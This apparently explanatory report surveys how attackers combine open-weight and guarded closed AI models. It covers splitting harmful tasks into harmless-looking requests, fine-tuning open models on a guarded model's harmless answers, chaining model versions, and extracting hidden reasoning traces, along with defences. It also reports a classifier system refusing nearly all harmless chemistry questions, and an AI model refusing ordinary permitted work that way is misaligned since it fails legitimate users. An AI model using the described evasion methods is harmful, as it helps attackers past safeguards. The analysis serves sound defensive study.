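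In a small experiment, two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters sent questions to a larger model protected by filters, and answered multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting biology questions leaked 0.95 units on average, compared with 0.43 for a common jailbreak, and the filters flagged splitting less often. In chemistry, Mistral 7B's advantage from splitting was not statistically significant.

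### Tests on newer models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) criticises the tasks in both of these experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not refuse the example tasks Jones and colleagues provided, so an attacker could have asked those models directly. Two Claude models also answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the collection Glukhov and colleagues drew on. Brown and colleagues found that splitting a question makes the final answer worse when a model is willing to answer it directly.

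Brown and colleagues therefore built a set of questions that a weak open-weight model can't answer, that well-guarded models refuse, and that a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. Only about 1% of the candidate questions met all three conditions, which left 50 biology questions and a smaller set on hacking. They define uplift as the attack's success rate minus the success rate of the weak model on its own. Their main weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did little better than guessing on these questions.

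GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3% by splitting each question into smaller ones and combining GPT-5's answers, and 50.6% after further training in how to split questions. GPT-5 answered only about half of the smaller questions, so its safeguards still had some effect.

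Splitting had less of an advantage against models that refused less. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65% when asked directly, 82% with the improved splitting method and 89% with the best jailbreaks. The gain from splitting was also smaller on hacking questions, which models refused less often.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, June 2026) tests actions rather than answers to multiple-choice questions. Fifty such questions can't show whether anyone could carry out a harmful project. The study's 253 tasks require AI agents to work with databases, email-like messaging and other office systems, and the harmful goals include data theft and financial crime. GPT-4o, a closed model, split each task into an average of about six steps. Three separate safety classifiers, given each step on its own, labelled about 97% of the steps harmless. Leading closed agents refused most of the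 tasks when given them whole, but they refused very few of the steps and often completed the harmful goal that way.

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a set-up closer to Jones and colleagues' original. An open-weight Qwen model with its refusals removed split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and combined the answers. The researchers changed only the model that answered the questions, and four other models judged which combined result would help more with the harmful goal. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models could give more useful answers. GPT-5.2 was competitive with the other models even though it partly refused 19% of the questions, the highest rate in the test. Its partial answers could still be enough for the Qwen model to use. DeepSeek's model refused outright more often, and its results were less harmful.

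Liao and colleagues also prove that better models can bring this risk closer to the risk already present in their training data. The risk from combining k answers differs from the risk in the data by at most √(kΔ/2), where Δ measures how far a model's answers are from that data on average. Better training makes Δ smaller, but it increases the danger only if the data already contains the scattered ingredients. The experiment ranked the answering models against one another, so it didn't measure how much the Qwen model could have done alone. Human experts didn't check the judges' choices, and some of the judges often disagreed.

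Attackers already split tasks. Brown and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the operators broke intrusions into many plausible-looking requests to Claude. This shows that splitting can get past a closed model's refusals, but it isn't evidence that attackers pair closed models with open-weight ones. Anthropic found and banned the accounts, which is some evidence that monitoring across requests works.

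### Whether a capable open-weight model makes splitting unnecessary

An attacker who can download a model that does the whole task has no reason to involve a closed model whose developer may be watching. Kothamasu and colleagues accept this point and designed their benchmark to include only tasks too hard for a weak model without safeguards.

For some kinds of harm, many tasks don't meet that requirement. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compares how much help models give when a user breaks a scam into innocent-looking requests. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with its safeguards removed scored higher than most of the guarded models, and larger or newer models did not consistently score better. A fraudster who needs persuasive messages gains little from a frontier model's extra ability.

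Brown and colleagues' biology questions are harder, but the stronger open-weight models could answer many of them too. The researchers repeated the splitting attack with four of these models in place of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | About 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
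| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5. It also did better alone than Qwen2.5-7B did with GPT-5's help, so an attacker would have gained more by downloading a better open-weight model than by splitting questions. The large gains for Llama and Kimi are partly misleading because those models refused some of the questions, and an attacker could have removed their refusals. However, a Qwen3 model had helped select the questions, which may have raised Qwen3-235B's score, and Qwen3-235B still gained 12 points with Gemini's help.

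Brown and colleagues give several reasons why splitting a task could remain useful even if open-weight models catch up overall. A closed model may run much faster than anything the attacker can afford, come with better tools, or be better at one part of the task. These advantages are plausible, but Brown and colleagues did not measure them in their experiments.

Splitting a task is worthwhile only if the open-weight model can't do it alone, the hard part looks harmless enough for the closed model to do, and the open-weight model can do the rest. A better open-weight model can do more of the remaining work, but it also needs help with fewer tasks. This may be why Llama 2 70B gained so much from Claude, while Llama 2 13B, which is weaker, and Mixtral, which needed less help, gained little.

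By late 2026, an attacker would have little reason to split an attack on a small, undefended company network, since Kimi K3.1 Pro can complete one alone. Splitting could matter more for tasks that only the newest closed models can do, such as breaking into AISI's hardest network. But the difficult part of that attack is finding a way in, which is hard to present as an innocent request. Splitting is most dangerous for tasks where most of the difficulty lies in ordinary programming, analysis or science, and that danger lasts until an open-weight model can do that work as well.

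## Training an open-weight model on a guarded model's harmless answers

An attacker can also combine two models before attempting a harmful task. In an elicitation attack, the attacker asks a guarded closed model harmless questions in a field close to the harmful task, then fine-tunes an open-weight model on the answers. The open-weight model already doesn't refuse the harmful task but does it badly. The attacker hopes that training on the more capable model's harmless answers will make the open-weight model more competent.

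In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues tested this on tasks involving chemical weapons. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, whose models were the main teacher models. Erik Jones, who had led the earlier experiments on splitting tasks between models, was also on the team.

This method is ordinary distillation with a narrower aim. It gives the closed model's developer less to detect than task splitting does, because the questions don't have to be pieces of the harmful task. A student or an industrial chemist might ask the same questions. After training, the attacker uses only the open-weight model.

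### How the experiment worked

Kaunismaa and colleagues used four open-weight models, with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters, that other people had already modified to never refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers to several thousand harmless chemistry questions. Although a real attacker would not need to, the team left out material that might directly help someone make a weapon, so that any improvement would have to come from harmless content.

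They tested each open-weight model on eight chemical weapons tasks before and after fine-tuning. Anthropic had used the same tasks to develop and test its classifiers, so the attack targeted the kind of help those classifiers were built to prevent.

Nobody carried out the instructions that the models wrote, so the results depend on how well the researchers could grade a written procedure. They tried two grading methods.

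The older method, a keyword rubric, counts how many expected technical terms appear in an answer, so it can give a high score to a procedure with its steps in an impossible order. In the team's own method, the anchored comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the answer with reference answers on each main part of the task. Scores run from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the references.

To check both methods, chemical weapons experts read 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks and chose the more useful answer in each pair. The anchored comparison agreed with the experts 88% of the time. The keyword rubric agreed with them 75% of the time, only slightly more often than always choosing the longer answer (72%). The anchored comparison also tends to favour longer answers, so the researchers kept the models' answers to similar lengths in nearly all of their experiments.

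The team also planted realistic mistakes in good answers. The anchored comparison lowered the score for about half of the mistakes, and the rubric did so for about a tenth. The researchers then graded published procedures, vetted by expert chemists, for harmless substances. The anchored comparison gave these procedures 4.6 on average, compared with 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 0.8 for Llama 3.3 70B's. The rubric rated the vetted procedures no higher than Llama's answers.

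These checks are good evidence that the anchored comparison can distinguish a better answer from a worse one, but much weaker evidence that a high-scoring answer would work, because one wrong step can ruin a chemical procedure and the grader missed about half of the planted mistakes.

### Measuring the gap recovered

Kaunismaa and colleagues report their results as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let W be the score of the weak open-weight model before fine-tuning, F its score afterwards, and S the score of the strong closed model with its refusals bypassed. Then

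PGR = (F − W) / (S − W)

Suppose the weak model scores 1, the strong model 3.5 and the fine-tuned model 2. Fine-tuning has closed 1 point of the 2.5-point gap, so the PGR is 40%. The PGR would be 120% if the fine-tuned model scored 4, above the strong model, and −20% if it scored 0.5, below the weak model.

The percentage depends on which strong model sets the upper end of the gap. If a newer closed model scored 6 on the same task, the fine-tuned model, with its score of 2, would have closed only 20% of the gap, but it would be no less dangerous.

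PGR also becomes erratic when the two models start with similar scores. With a gap of 0.1 points, a chance improvement of 0.2 points would count as 200%. The researchers therefore left out tasks where the strong model's lead was less than four times its standard error, and averaged the PGR over the rest.

### What harmless answers taught the models

Fine-tuning on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless answers recovered 38.8% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B, the most of the four models. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%. The keyword rubric gave a higher figure for Llama 3.3 70B, 61.5%, but it is the less trustworthy measure.

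The team repeated the training without Claude, using chemistry textbooks for some models and answers the models had written themselves for others. Both kinds of training produced small gains or made the models worse, even though the textbook set contained more text than Claude's answers. Practice at answering questions in the right format therefore can't explain the improvement. But the textbooks were at school and undergraduate level, so the comparison doesn't show how much an attacker could gain from more advanced public material.

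Putting Claude's answers in the prompt as examples, without fine-tuning, recovered at most 17.5% of the gap. The researchers caution that they set up this test slightly differently from the main one.

It is less clear what the fine-tuned model had learned. On one task, Llama 3.3 70B never named a correct way to make the substance before fine-tuning, but did so in 11% of its answers afterwards. On another task, the rate fell from 23% to zero. Each task had only 40 answers, so 11% is about four. When the researchers supplied the correct method in the prompt, the fine-tuned model generally used it at least as well as the original model. Much of the gain may therefore have come from better general chemistry skill, with a few facts gained and a few lost.

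The gains also tended to be smallest on tasks that involved making a substance, which suggests that an attacker could still lack help with an essential step.

### How close the field has to be

The researchers also trained Llama 3.3 70B on Claude's answers in six fields. Training on answers from the field closest to the test tasks recovered 33.7% of the gap, and training on a neighbouring part of the same subject recovered 28.6%. More distant fields recovered less than 18%, and one recovered only 7.4%.

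This drop suggests that the model learned more than Claude's writing style. Answers in every field had similar lengths and layouts, so if imitating the style were enough, training on answers from a distant field should have helped about as much as training on answers from a close one.

The result also qualifies Anthropic's argument that distillation spreads dangerous ability by passing on general reasoning, because training on material from distant fields helped only a little. The result and the argument are still compatible, since the campaigns against Claude collected millions of exchanges and this experiment used thousands.

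Even the gain from training on distant fields may be overstated. Training on biology recovered 16.9% of the gap, but one of the eight tasks was mainly about a biological weapon and accounted for an unusually large part of the gain. Other tasks partly tested skills that many sciences share, such as working safely in a laboratory.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a review of new research, calls the finding "somewhat encouraging" because a developer might need to restrict only a narrow range of answers. That range would still cover a lot of legitimate work, so a developer that withheld those answers from everyone would be refusing chemists and students to stop a few attackers.

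### How much the safeguards helped

The team's comparison of harmless and harmful training data is the most useful experiment for judging what safeguards on closed models still prevent. The team bypassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals to get answers to questions about chemical weapons, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on those answers. These answers stand in for what an attacker could collect if Claude had no safeguards. The team produced the harmless set in the same way, so the two sets differed mainly in subject.

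The table compares this experiment with two others. In every row, the open-weight model is Llama 3.3 70B, and the upper end of the gap is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

| Experiment | Teacher | Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of safeguards | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful | 50.9% |
| Effect of safeguards | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless | 33.7% |
| Effect of a newer teacher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless | 38.8% |
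| Effect of a newer teacher | Claude 4 Opus | Harmless | 71.1% |
| Effect of strict classifiers | Claude 3.6 Sonnet, no classifiers | Harmless | 47.2% |
| Effect of strict classifiers | Classifier-guarded system | Harmless | 49.0% |

Limiting the attacker to harmless answers reduced the gain from 50.9% to 33.7%, a cut of about a third. The true reduction could be larger or smaller. The experiment may understate what safeguards prevent because the harmful training set left out the substances in the test tasks, while an attacker facing no safeguards would ask about the intended substance directly.

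The experiment could also have underestimated the safeguards' effect. If bypassing Claude's refusals made its answers worse, the harmful data would have been poorer than an unguarded model's. Kaunismaa and colleagues checked this on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, and Claude scored slightly higher with the bypass (2.85) than without it (2.75). They suspect that, if anything, they overestimated the effect.

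The cut of a third applies only to what an attacker can gain through training. Without safeguards, the attacker could ask Claude the harmful question directly, which by definition closes the whole gap. An elicitation attack takes more work and gives the attacker between a third and two fifths of that benefit. The safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were therefore still worth having on these tasks.

### What a better teacher changes

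Training on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus helped the attacker more than training on harmful answers from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Switching to the newer model raised the share of the gap recovered from 38.8% to 71.1%, an increase of 32 percentage points, compared with 17 points from removing the safeguards.

The team trained the same open-weight model on answers to the same harmless questions from successive Anthropic and OpenAI models. For both companies, answers from each new release improved the open-weight model more than answers from the previous one. More training data also helped on some tasks, but on others the gains levelled off early.

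The 71.1% figure is the average share of the gap between Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Llama recovered, although its training data came from Claude 4 Opus. If Opus is better at these tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama recovered a smaller share of the gap to Opus. On average, the fine-tuned Llama still fell short of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been at the frontier less than a year before. On one task it far outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a PGR of about 180%. If the 71.1% figure weights all eight tasks equally, the other seven averaged about 56%.

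Safeguards still help when the teacher is a newer model. Harmful answers from Opus would probably have taught Llama more than its harmless ones did, but the researchers didn't test this. The results do show that as a closed model becomes more capable, a safeguard can hold back the same share of its ability while the amount that gets past keeps increasing. A developer that tested an open-weight model only at release would miss this, because the model can become more dangerous later, when someone else releases a better closed model.

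### A system that refused almost everything

Kaunismaa and colleagues also attacked the system Anthropic had built to demonstrate its classifiers. Earlier testers had spent thousands of hours trying to jailbreak it, with few broad successes. At first it also blocked the elicitation attack, refusing 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions. It even refused to name a chemical that is easy and safe to make.

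The researchers then changed the kind of question they asked and collected about 4,000 harmless answers from the system. Training on these answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for answers Claude 3.6 Sonnet gave to the original questions without the classifiers. The classifiers gave no measurable protection in this comparison, even though they blocked many harmless questions. But the new questions may have been better training material than the original ones, so the comparison can't isolate the classifiers' effect.

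The classifiers forced the team to find another approach, and a less skilled attacker might have given up. But they did so by refusing harmless questions, which developers try to avoid because it drives customers away. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down from 0.38%. They also evaluate each answer in the context of the whole conversation, which helps against a harmful request broken into pieces. Neither change should help much against an elicitation attack, because the whole conversation is harmless.

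Defences against large distillation campaigns may not help much either. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A 99% cut would have reduced Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to about 1.5 million, still hundreds of times as many as this experiment needed. A small attack would also lack the coordinated traffic from hundreds of accounts that exposed the large campaigns.

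OpenAI has concentrated on hiding its models' reasoning. O'Shei reports that a test attack extracted protected reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and only 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. Hiding the reasoning should make OpenAI's models less useful for training other models. But the attack on Claude used ordinary answers, which a developer can't hide from its customers.

### From written answers to real harm

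The experiment covered eight tasks in one field, and experts checked the grading on only four of them. In their conference slides, the researchers ask whether the attack would work in biology, where success may depend more on knowing particular facts. The model seems to have learned skill more readily than facts from the harmless answers, so the attack may work less well in biology. It could work better for hacking because defensive and offensive skills overlap, but OpenAI's experiment with defensive security data was not designed to measure how much harmless data alone improves a model's attacks.

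A model that writes better instructions may also not make its user more successful. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one set of long-form virology questions, however, novices with access did no better than those who had only the internet.

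Written tests can't measure some of the difficulties of laboratory work, such as handling materials and noticing when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a large randomised trial of novices in a laboratory, notes that earlier hands-on studies were rare and mostly either very small or short. Making a chemical weapon also requires materials, equipment and secrecy. The 71.1% recovery on written tasks therefore doesn't measure how close an attacker is to having a weapon.

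No independent team appears to have published a replication, but other researchers have begun to treat the attack as a reason to strengthen open-weight models before release. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject later. They first showed that existing unlearning methods don't prevent this. They measured how readily a small Qwen model could reproduce a set of facts it had never been taught. One unlearning method cut the model's score to 0.032, but fine-tuning on those facts raised it to 0.257.

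Li and colleagues' own method finds the parts of the network that change most when the model starts to learn the forbidden subject, and alters them so that further training barely affects them. It resisted later fine-tuning better than the existing methods did. But Li and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model on the forbidden subject itself. An elicitation attack uses a harmless, neighbouring subject, and a defence that stopped the model from learning that subject would also make it harder to adapt for legitimate work.

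The models in the main experiment are now old. Anyone can download an open-weight model that is generally much more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an attacker has little reason to train Llama 3.3 70B towards that level. The attack matters today only if harmless answers from a current closed model can still improve a current open-weight one. The gap between them may be smaller, leaving less to gain, and fine-tuning a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes far more computing power than fine-tuning Llama. But a stronger open-weight model needs less help to become dangerous, so a small improvement could matter more than Llama's large one.

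## Attacks that use several versions of a model

Developers usually replace a model with newer versions and sell smaller, cheaper versions alongside it. If the weights are public, other people also make their own versions. An attacker can choose among all of them.

A developer can fix or withdraw an old closed version, but not an open-weight one that people have copied. Open-weight versions therefore accumulate with every release, while developers both add and retire closed ones.

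### Why each release can add attacks

Suppose an attack consists of several steps. A version helps with a step only if it is able to do the step and willing to do it, meaning that neither its refusals nor the filters around it get in the way. Let c(v, s) = 1 if version v is both able and willing to do step s, and 0 otherwise. If V is the set of versions the attacker can use, the attack is possible only if

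min over s of [ max over v in V of c(v, s) ] = 1

This means that every step has at least one version that will do it. A developer that tests versions one at a time checks something different, which is whether any single version will do every step:

max over v in V of [ min over s of c(v, s) ] = 1

The first condition holds whenever the second does, but it can also hold alone. Testing each version separately misses the attacks for which only the first condition holds.

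Adding a version to V can make new attacks possible but never prevents one. Removing a version can stop an attack, but only closed versions can be removed. The set of steps that open-weight versions will carry out therefore never shrinks, although an attack may stop working when defenders repair its target.

Attacks that combine models complicate the marginal risk argument that a new open-weight model adds little danger if attackers can already download one nearly as good. The argument is right when the new model would only replace an old one. But a new model might instead be able to do the one step of an attack that older models can't, and its release would then be more dangerous because attackers already have models for the other steps.

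The formula leaves out reliability. If each of three steps works 80% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole attack works about 51% of the time. Attackers can repeat a failed step, but only if they can recognise the failure. They also have to know which version to use for each step.

A bigger limitation is that an old version adds nothing if a newer one can do everything it could. People can strip the refusals from open-weight models, so a strong new model will usually do whatever its predecessors did. Old versions matter mostly when the new one lacks an ability they had. Moonshot reportedly reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, and developers that filter dangerous text out of training data hope to create similar gaps. An attacker could use another downloadable model, such as GLM-5.3, for the steps that Kimi does badly. AISI tested Kimi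 alone, so its results don't show how well such a pair would work.

### An invented example

A fictional model called Heron has three versions in circulation. Heron 3 is closed and strong. Heron 1 is old, weak and open-weight, and someone has removed its refusals. A translation company has fine-tuned the original Heron 1 on Estonian business documents and published the result, Heron 1-Estonian, which still has most of its refusals. An attacker wants to trick an Estonian company into paying a false invoice.

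| Step | Heron 3 | Heron 1, refusals removed | Heron 1-Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out from thousands of documents who pays whom | Yes | Not able | Not able |
| Draft a message posing as a supplier | Refuses | Yes | Refuses |
| Put the message into fluent business Estonian | Refuses | Not able | Yes |

Heron 3 is capable of all three steps but completes only the first, which looks like office work. It detects the fraud in the other two and refuses them. Heron 1 drafts the message, but it can't process the documents or translate into Estonian. The translation company's version refuses to draft a fraudulent message, but it doesn't detect the fraud in a text it only has to translate.

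If a tester gave each of the three versions the whole job, each would fail and so look safe. But an attacker with access to all three could use them together to finish the job.

Suppose Heron 3's developer retires it. The attacker can no longer do the first step, and the fraud stops. A year later, another company publishes an open-weight model that is good at sorting through documents but otherwise unremarkable. The fraud becomes possible again, and nobody can withdraw the model that does the first step. The new model's developer may well have tested it for fraud and found nothing alarming.

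A real fraudster could probably find one open-weight model to do all three steps. Chains like this are more likely to matter for harder tasks, where no open-weight model can do every step.

### The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI hides its models' reasoning traces partly because competitors could train on them. In July 2026, a large group of users got the models to reveal the traces by reproducing protected reasoning from one conversation in another. According to OpenAI, the users "manipulated model interactions" so that the text came out in readable form, without breaking the company's encryption, getting into a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations.

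Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI traced the campaign's first low-level activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. That is an average of four prompts per user over two days, so an investigator who looked at one account at a time would have had little to notice. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

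OpenAI says that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, and that it is unclear whether the rest was related. OpenAI published no technical evidence for this and told Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Johnson's article includes no reply from Moonshot.

Other accusations make the attribution more plausible but don't confirm it. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names Moonshot as one of six companies that distilled American models, and lists extracting reasoning among the tactics such companies use. Researchers have also compared Claude's hidden reasoning with Kimi K3's. One of them, Joachim Schaeffer, cautioned in The Stack's *Stolen valor* that there was "no proof".

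Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July, nine days before the campaign peaked, so anything the operators collected at the peak came too late for that launch. If Moonshot was responsible, that material would have been more useful for a later model.

OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, and expanded its network monitoring. It also fixed the bug that let protected reasoning pass from one conversation to another. It said other AI models had the same vulnerability, and shared what it knew with groups including the Frontier Model Forum.

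The operators of the July campaign used separate conversations, but it is uncertain whether they also used a second, less guarded model. OpenAI's phrase "manipulated model interactions" could describe the use of one model or two, and Johnson writes only that they put the request to "the model in a separate conversation". Separate research by Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a stronger model's hidden reasoning could leak through a weaker, less safeguarded model from the same company.

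### The weakest version in service

Panfilov and colleagues' finding means that a developer can train its best model to keep its reasoning private and still have that reasoning exposed through a cheaper one. Besides trade secrets, this can reveal hazardous information, which in some of their tests appeared in the hidden reasoning even though the strong model's visible answer had refused the request. The Stack reports that the weaker model lacked protections that newer models had.

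OpenAI has since measured how often attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeed against two of its model versions. The success rate was 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), these are averages over in-house tests, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about two against the older version and about 500 against the newer one, so anyone who could use both would pick the older. GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement therefore does not protect GPT-6 Astra's reasoning as long as OpenAI keeps the older version in service without fixing it.

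How much this matters depends on which model's reasoning an attacker extracts. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is probably worth somewhat less to a competitor than its successor's, since training on a newer model's reasoning tends to produce a better model. It would be worse if an attacker could get the older model to reveal the newer one's reasoning, because they could then avoid the newer model's defences altogether. OpenAI has tried to prevent such attacks. O’Shei reports that OpenAI's API now ties protected reasoning to the messages before it and drops the reasoning if someone edits them.

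The two percentages don't show how much of the improvement comes from the model itself. OpenAI also uses classifiers that look for leaked reasoning in what a model sends to other software, and it could use them with older versions too. The benchmark is OpenAI's own, so an attacker with a method it doesn't cover might do better than 0.2%.

The 54.0% is surprisingly high for a model released after OpenAI had shut down the July campaign. Either the defences OpenAI had by September left other routes of attack open, or OpenAI ran the test without some of those defences.

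O’Shei objects that the new protections hide reasoning that ordinary customers pay for and need to see, because it often shows the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong.

Companies that distill Claude already choose between its versions. Anthropic found that MiniMax moved to a new Claude model within a day of its release, presumably because it was more capable. Z.AI instead chose the older Claude Opus 4.6 for its weaker safeguards.

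Developers still have good reasons to keep old versions running. Customers build software around a particular version and may have to retest everything when it disappears. An old version is also usually less capable, which makes it safer in one respect. Anthropic relies on this when it passes some of Fable 5's biology requests to the weaker Opus 5. The worrying versions are those that are capable enough for a harmful step but have only older safeguards.

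### Fine-tunes and merges that nobody tests

Most versions of a popular open-weight model come from people other than its developer. One person might fine-tune it to program better, and another might remove the fine-tuned model's refusals. A third might then merge that model with a version trained on chemistry papers. The developer tested only the original. Each of the others may have checked that their own change worked, but none had much reason to test the final model for dangerous abilities.

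An attacker can merge several models into one instead of chaining them. The merged model may have skills that the attacker would otherwise have to get from two versions, without the refusals of either. The skills can also interfere with each other, so a merged model is sometimes worse than both of the originals.

There is better evidence about individual changes, such as removing refusals or training on a newer model's answers, than about whole sequences of them. Casper's count of roughly 7,000 models fine-tuned to lack safeguards doesn't show how many also gained a dangerous skill.

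Nobody could test all the combinations, because seven thousand models make about 24.5 million pairs and far more chains of three. Many of these models are probably close copies of others, so a tester could pick the few that are best at each kind of step and test those together. This would take much less work, but it could miss a specialised version that few people had noticed, like the Estonian one in the example.

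### Practising on an open relative

An attacker can also use an open-weight model purely to practice attacking a closed one. They can try thousands of jailbreaks on a private copy and study its internal workings without being banned. If one of the jailbreaks then works on the closed model, its developer sees only the final attempt.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used software to find jailbreaks on open-weight models, chiefly Vicuna. Some of these jailbreaks also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. They worked much more often on OpenAI's models than on Claude. The researchers suggested that this might be because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

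If that explanation is right, attacks developed on a distilled student may transfer well to its teacher. The campaigns against Claude could then have weakened its safeguards as well as copying its abilities, though this is speculation. A laboratory that publishes an open-weight relative of its closed models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, may run a similar risk.

The 2023 result is weaker evidence about current closed models. Their developers now protect them with classifiers, and an attacker can't privately test attacks on a classifier whose weights are secret. Many jailbreaks also fail to transfer between models. For example, simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 didn't work on Claude.

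### Operators who used several companies' models

By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding operators who seemed to use more than one AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that returned after an earlier ban. The operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. The report also mentions a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing and malware.

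The Russian operation passed work from one model to another. ChatGPT saved its operators some effort, but they probably would have managed without it, since they could have written the prompts themselves or asked almost any other chatbot.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports a case from February 2026 in which someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. According to Johnson, those reports mentioned Chinese models, such as DeepSeek, that the group ran on its own machines, and the group had probably prepared the campaign with a different model.

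In this case, the group seems to have responded to the refusal by taking the work elsewhere. The refusal may have slowed the group or made its work worse, but nobody outside the group knows by how much. OpenAI's monitoring was still useful, because the status reports revealed operations that the group was running with other companies' models. An operator who did all the work on private machines would not have exposed such operations this way.

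The group doesn't appear to have needed both models. Editing a status report is routine work that DeepSeek's model could have done too, and the other model replaced ChatGPT in the planning.

Many operations described as using several tools resemble a chain of models even less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages and reached their victims through text messages, social media advertisements or replies to posts about golf. These scams needed a way to reach people, but traditional scammers had managed without a language model.

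Chinese laboratories have had other reasons to use several American models. According to the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, they spread their requests across providers so that no single company would detect the whole operation, and their software switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. They also tried to copy the best abilities of each model. That aim requires several models, since each may be strongest at something different, but a laboratory that lost access to one could still train a somewhat weaker model on the outputs of the others.

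Z.AI's work on hacking exercises comes closest to a real chain of models, because one company's model wrote the solutions and Claude mainly graded them. But another capable model could probably have done the grading, and Z.AI was building a product rather than attacking anyone.

None of these operations has been shown to need every model it used. To show that, investigators would have to know what each model contributed and whether the operator could have got the same help elsewhere. A single company can rarely find this out. OpenAI, for example, can see what people send to ChatGPT but not what a downloaded model writes on someone's own computer. Chains that need every model could therefore exist unrecognised. They may also be rare because most attackers can use one model that doesn't refuse, which is easier to manage than three.

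## Defences and rules that look beyond a single model

A company that tests and monitors only its own model will miss most attacks that pass work between models. Some defences have a wider reach, from testing models before release to repairing the systems that attackers want to break into.

### Testing a release alongside other models

Suppose twenty models are available and an attack has five steps. A tester can find the steps that no model will do by trying every model on every step. This takes 100 tests, whereas trying every way to assign a model to each step would take 3.2 million. When another model comes out, the tester needs only five more tests to find out whether it will do a step that the others won't.

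This only works if the tester has guessed the steps correctly. An attacker may divide the task differently, and a model that does a step well alone may do it badly when it starts from another model's output. The tester should therefore also run the most promising chains from beginning to end. The results go out of date with every model release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Testers must estimate what an attacker could achieve with the model, using a version that rarely refuses and the best supporting software available. The rules don't require them to test it in combination with another company's model, and OpenAI could not easily do so, because competitors have little reason to give it versions without safeguards. Government institutes are better placed to run such tests, since UK AISI and CAISI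 already had access to the leading American models with their safeguards off when they tested Kimi K3.

Joint testing has little effect on honest users apart from some delay, but a bad result can be hard to act on. If a closed model's only contribution to an attack is ordinary programming, its developer can't stop the attack without refusing ordinary programming requests. The other model's developer can hold that model back only if it is the new one and its weights are not yet public.

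### What open-weight developers can test

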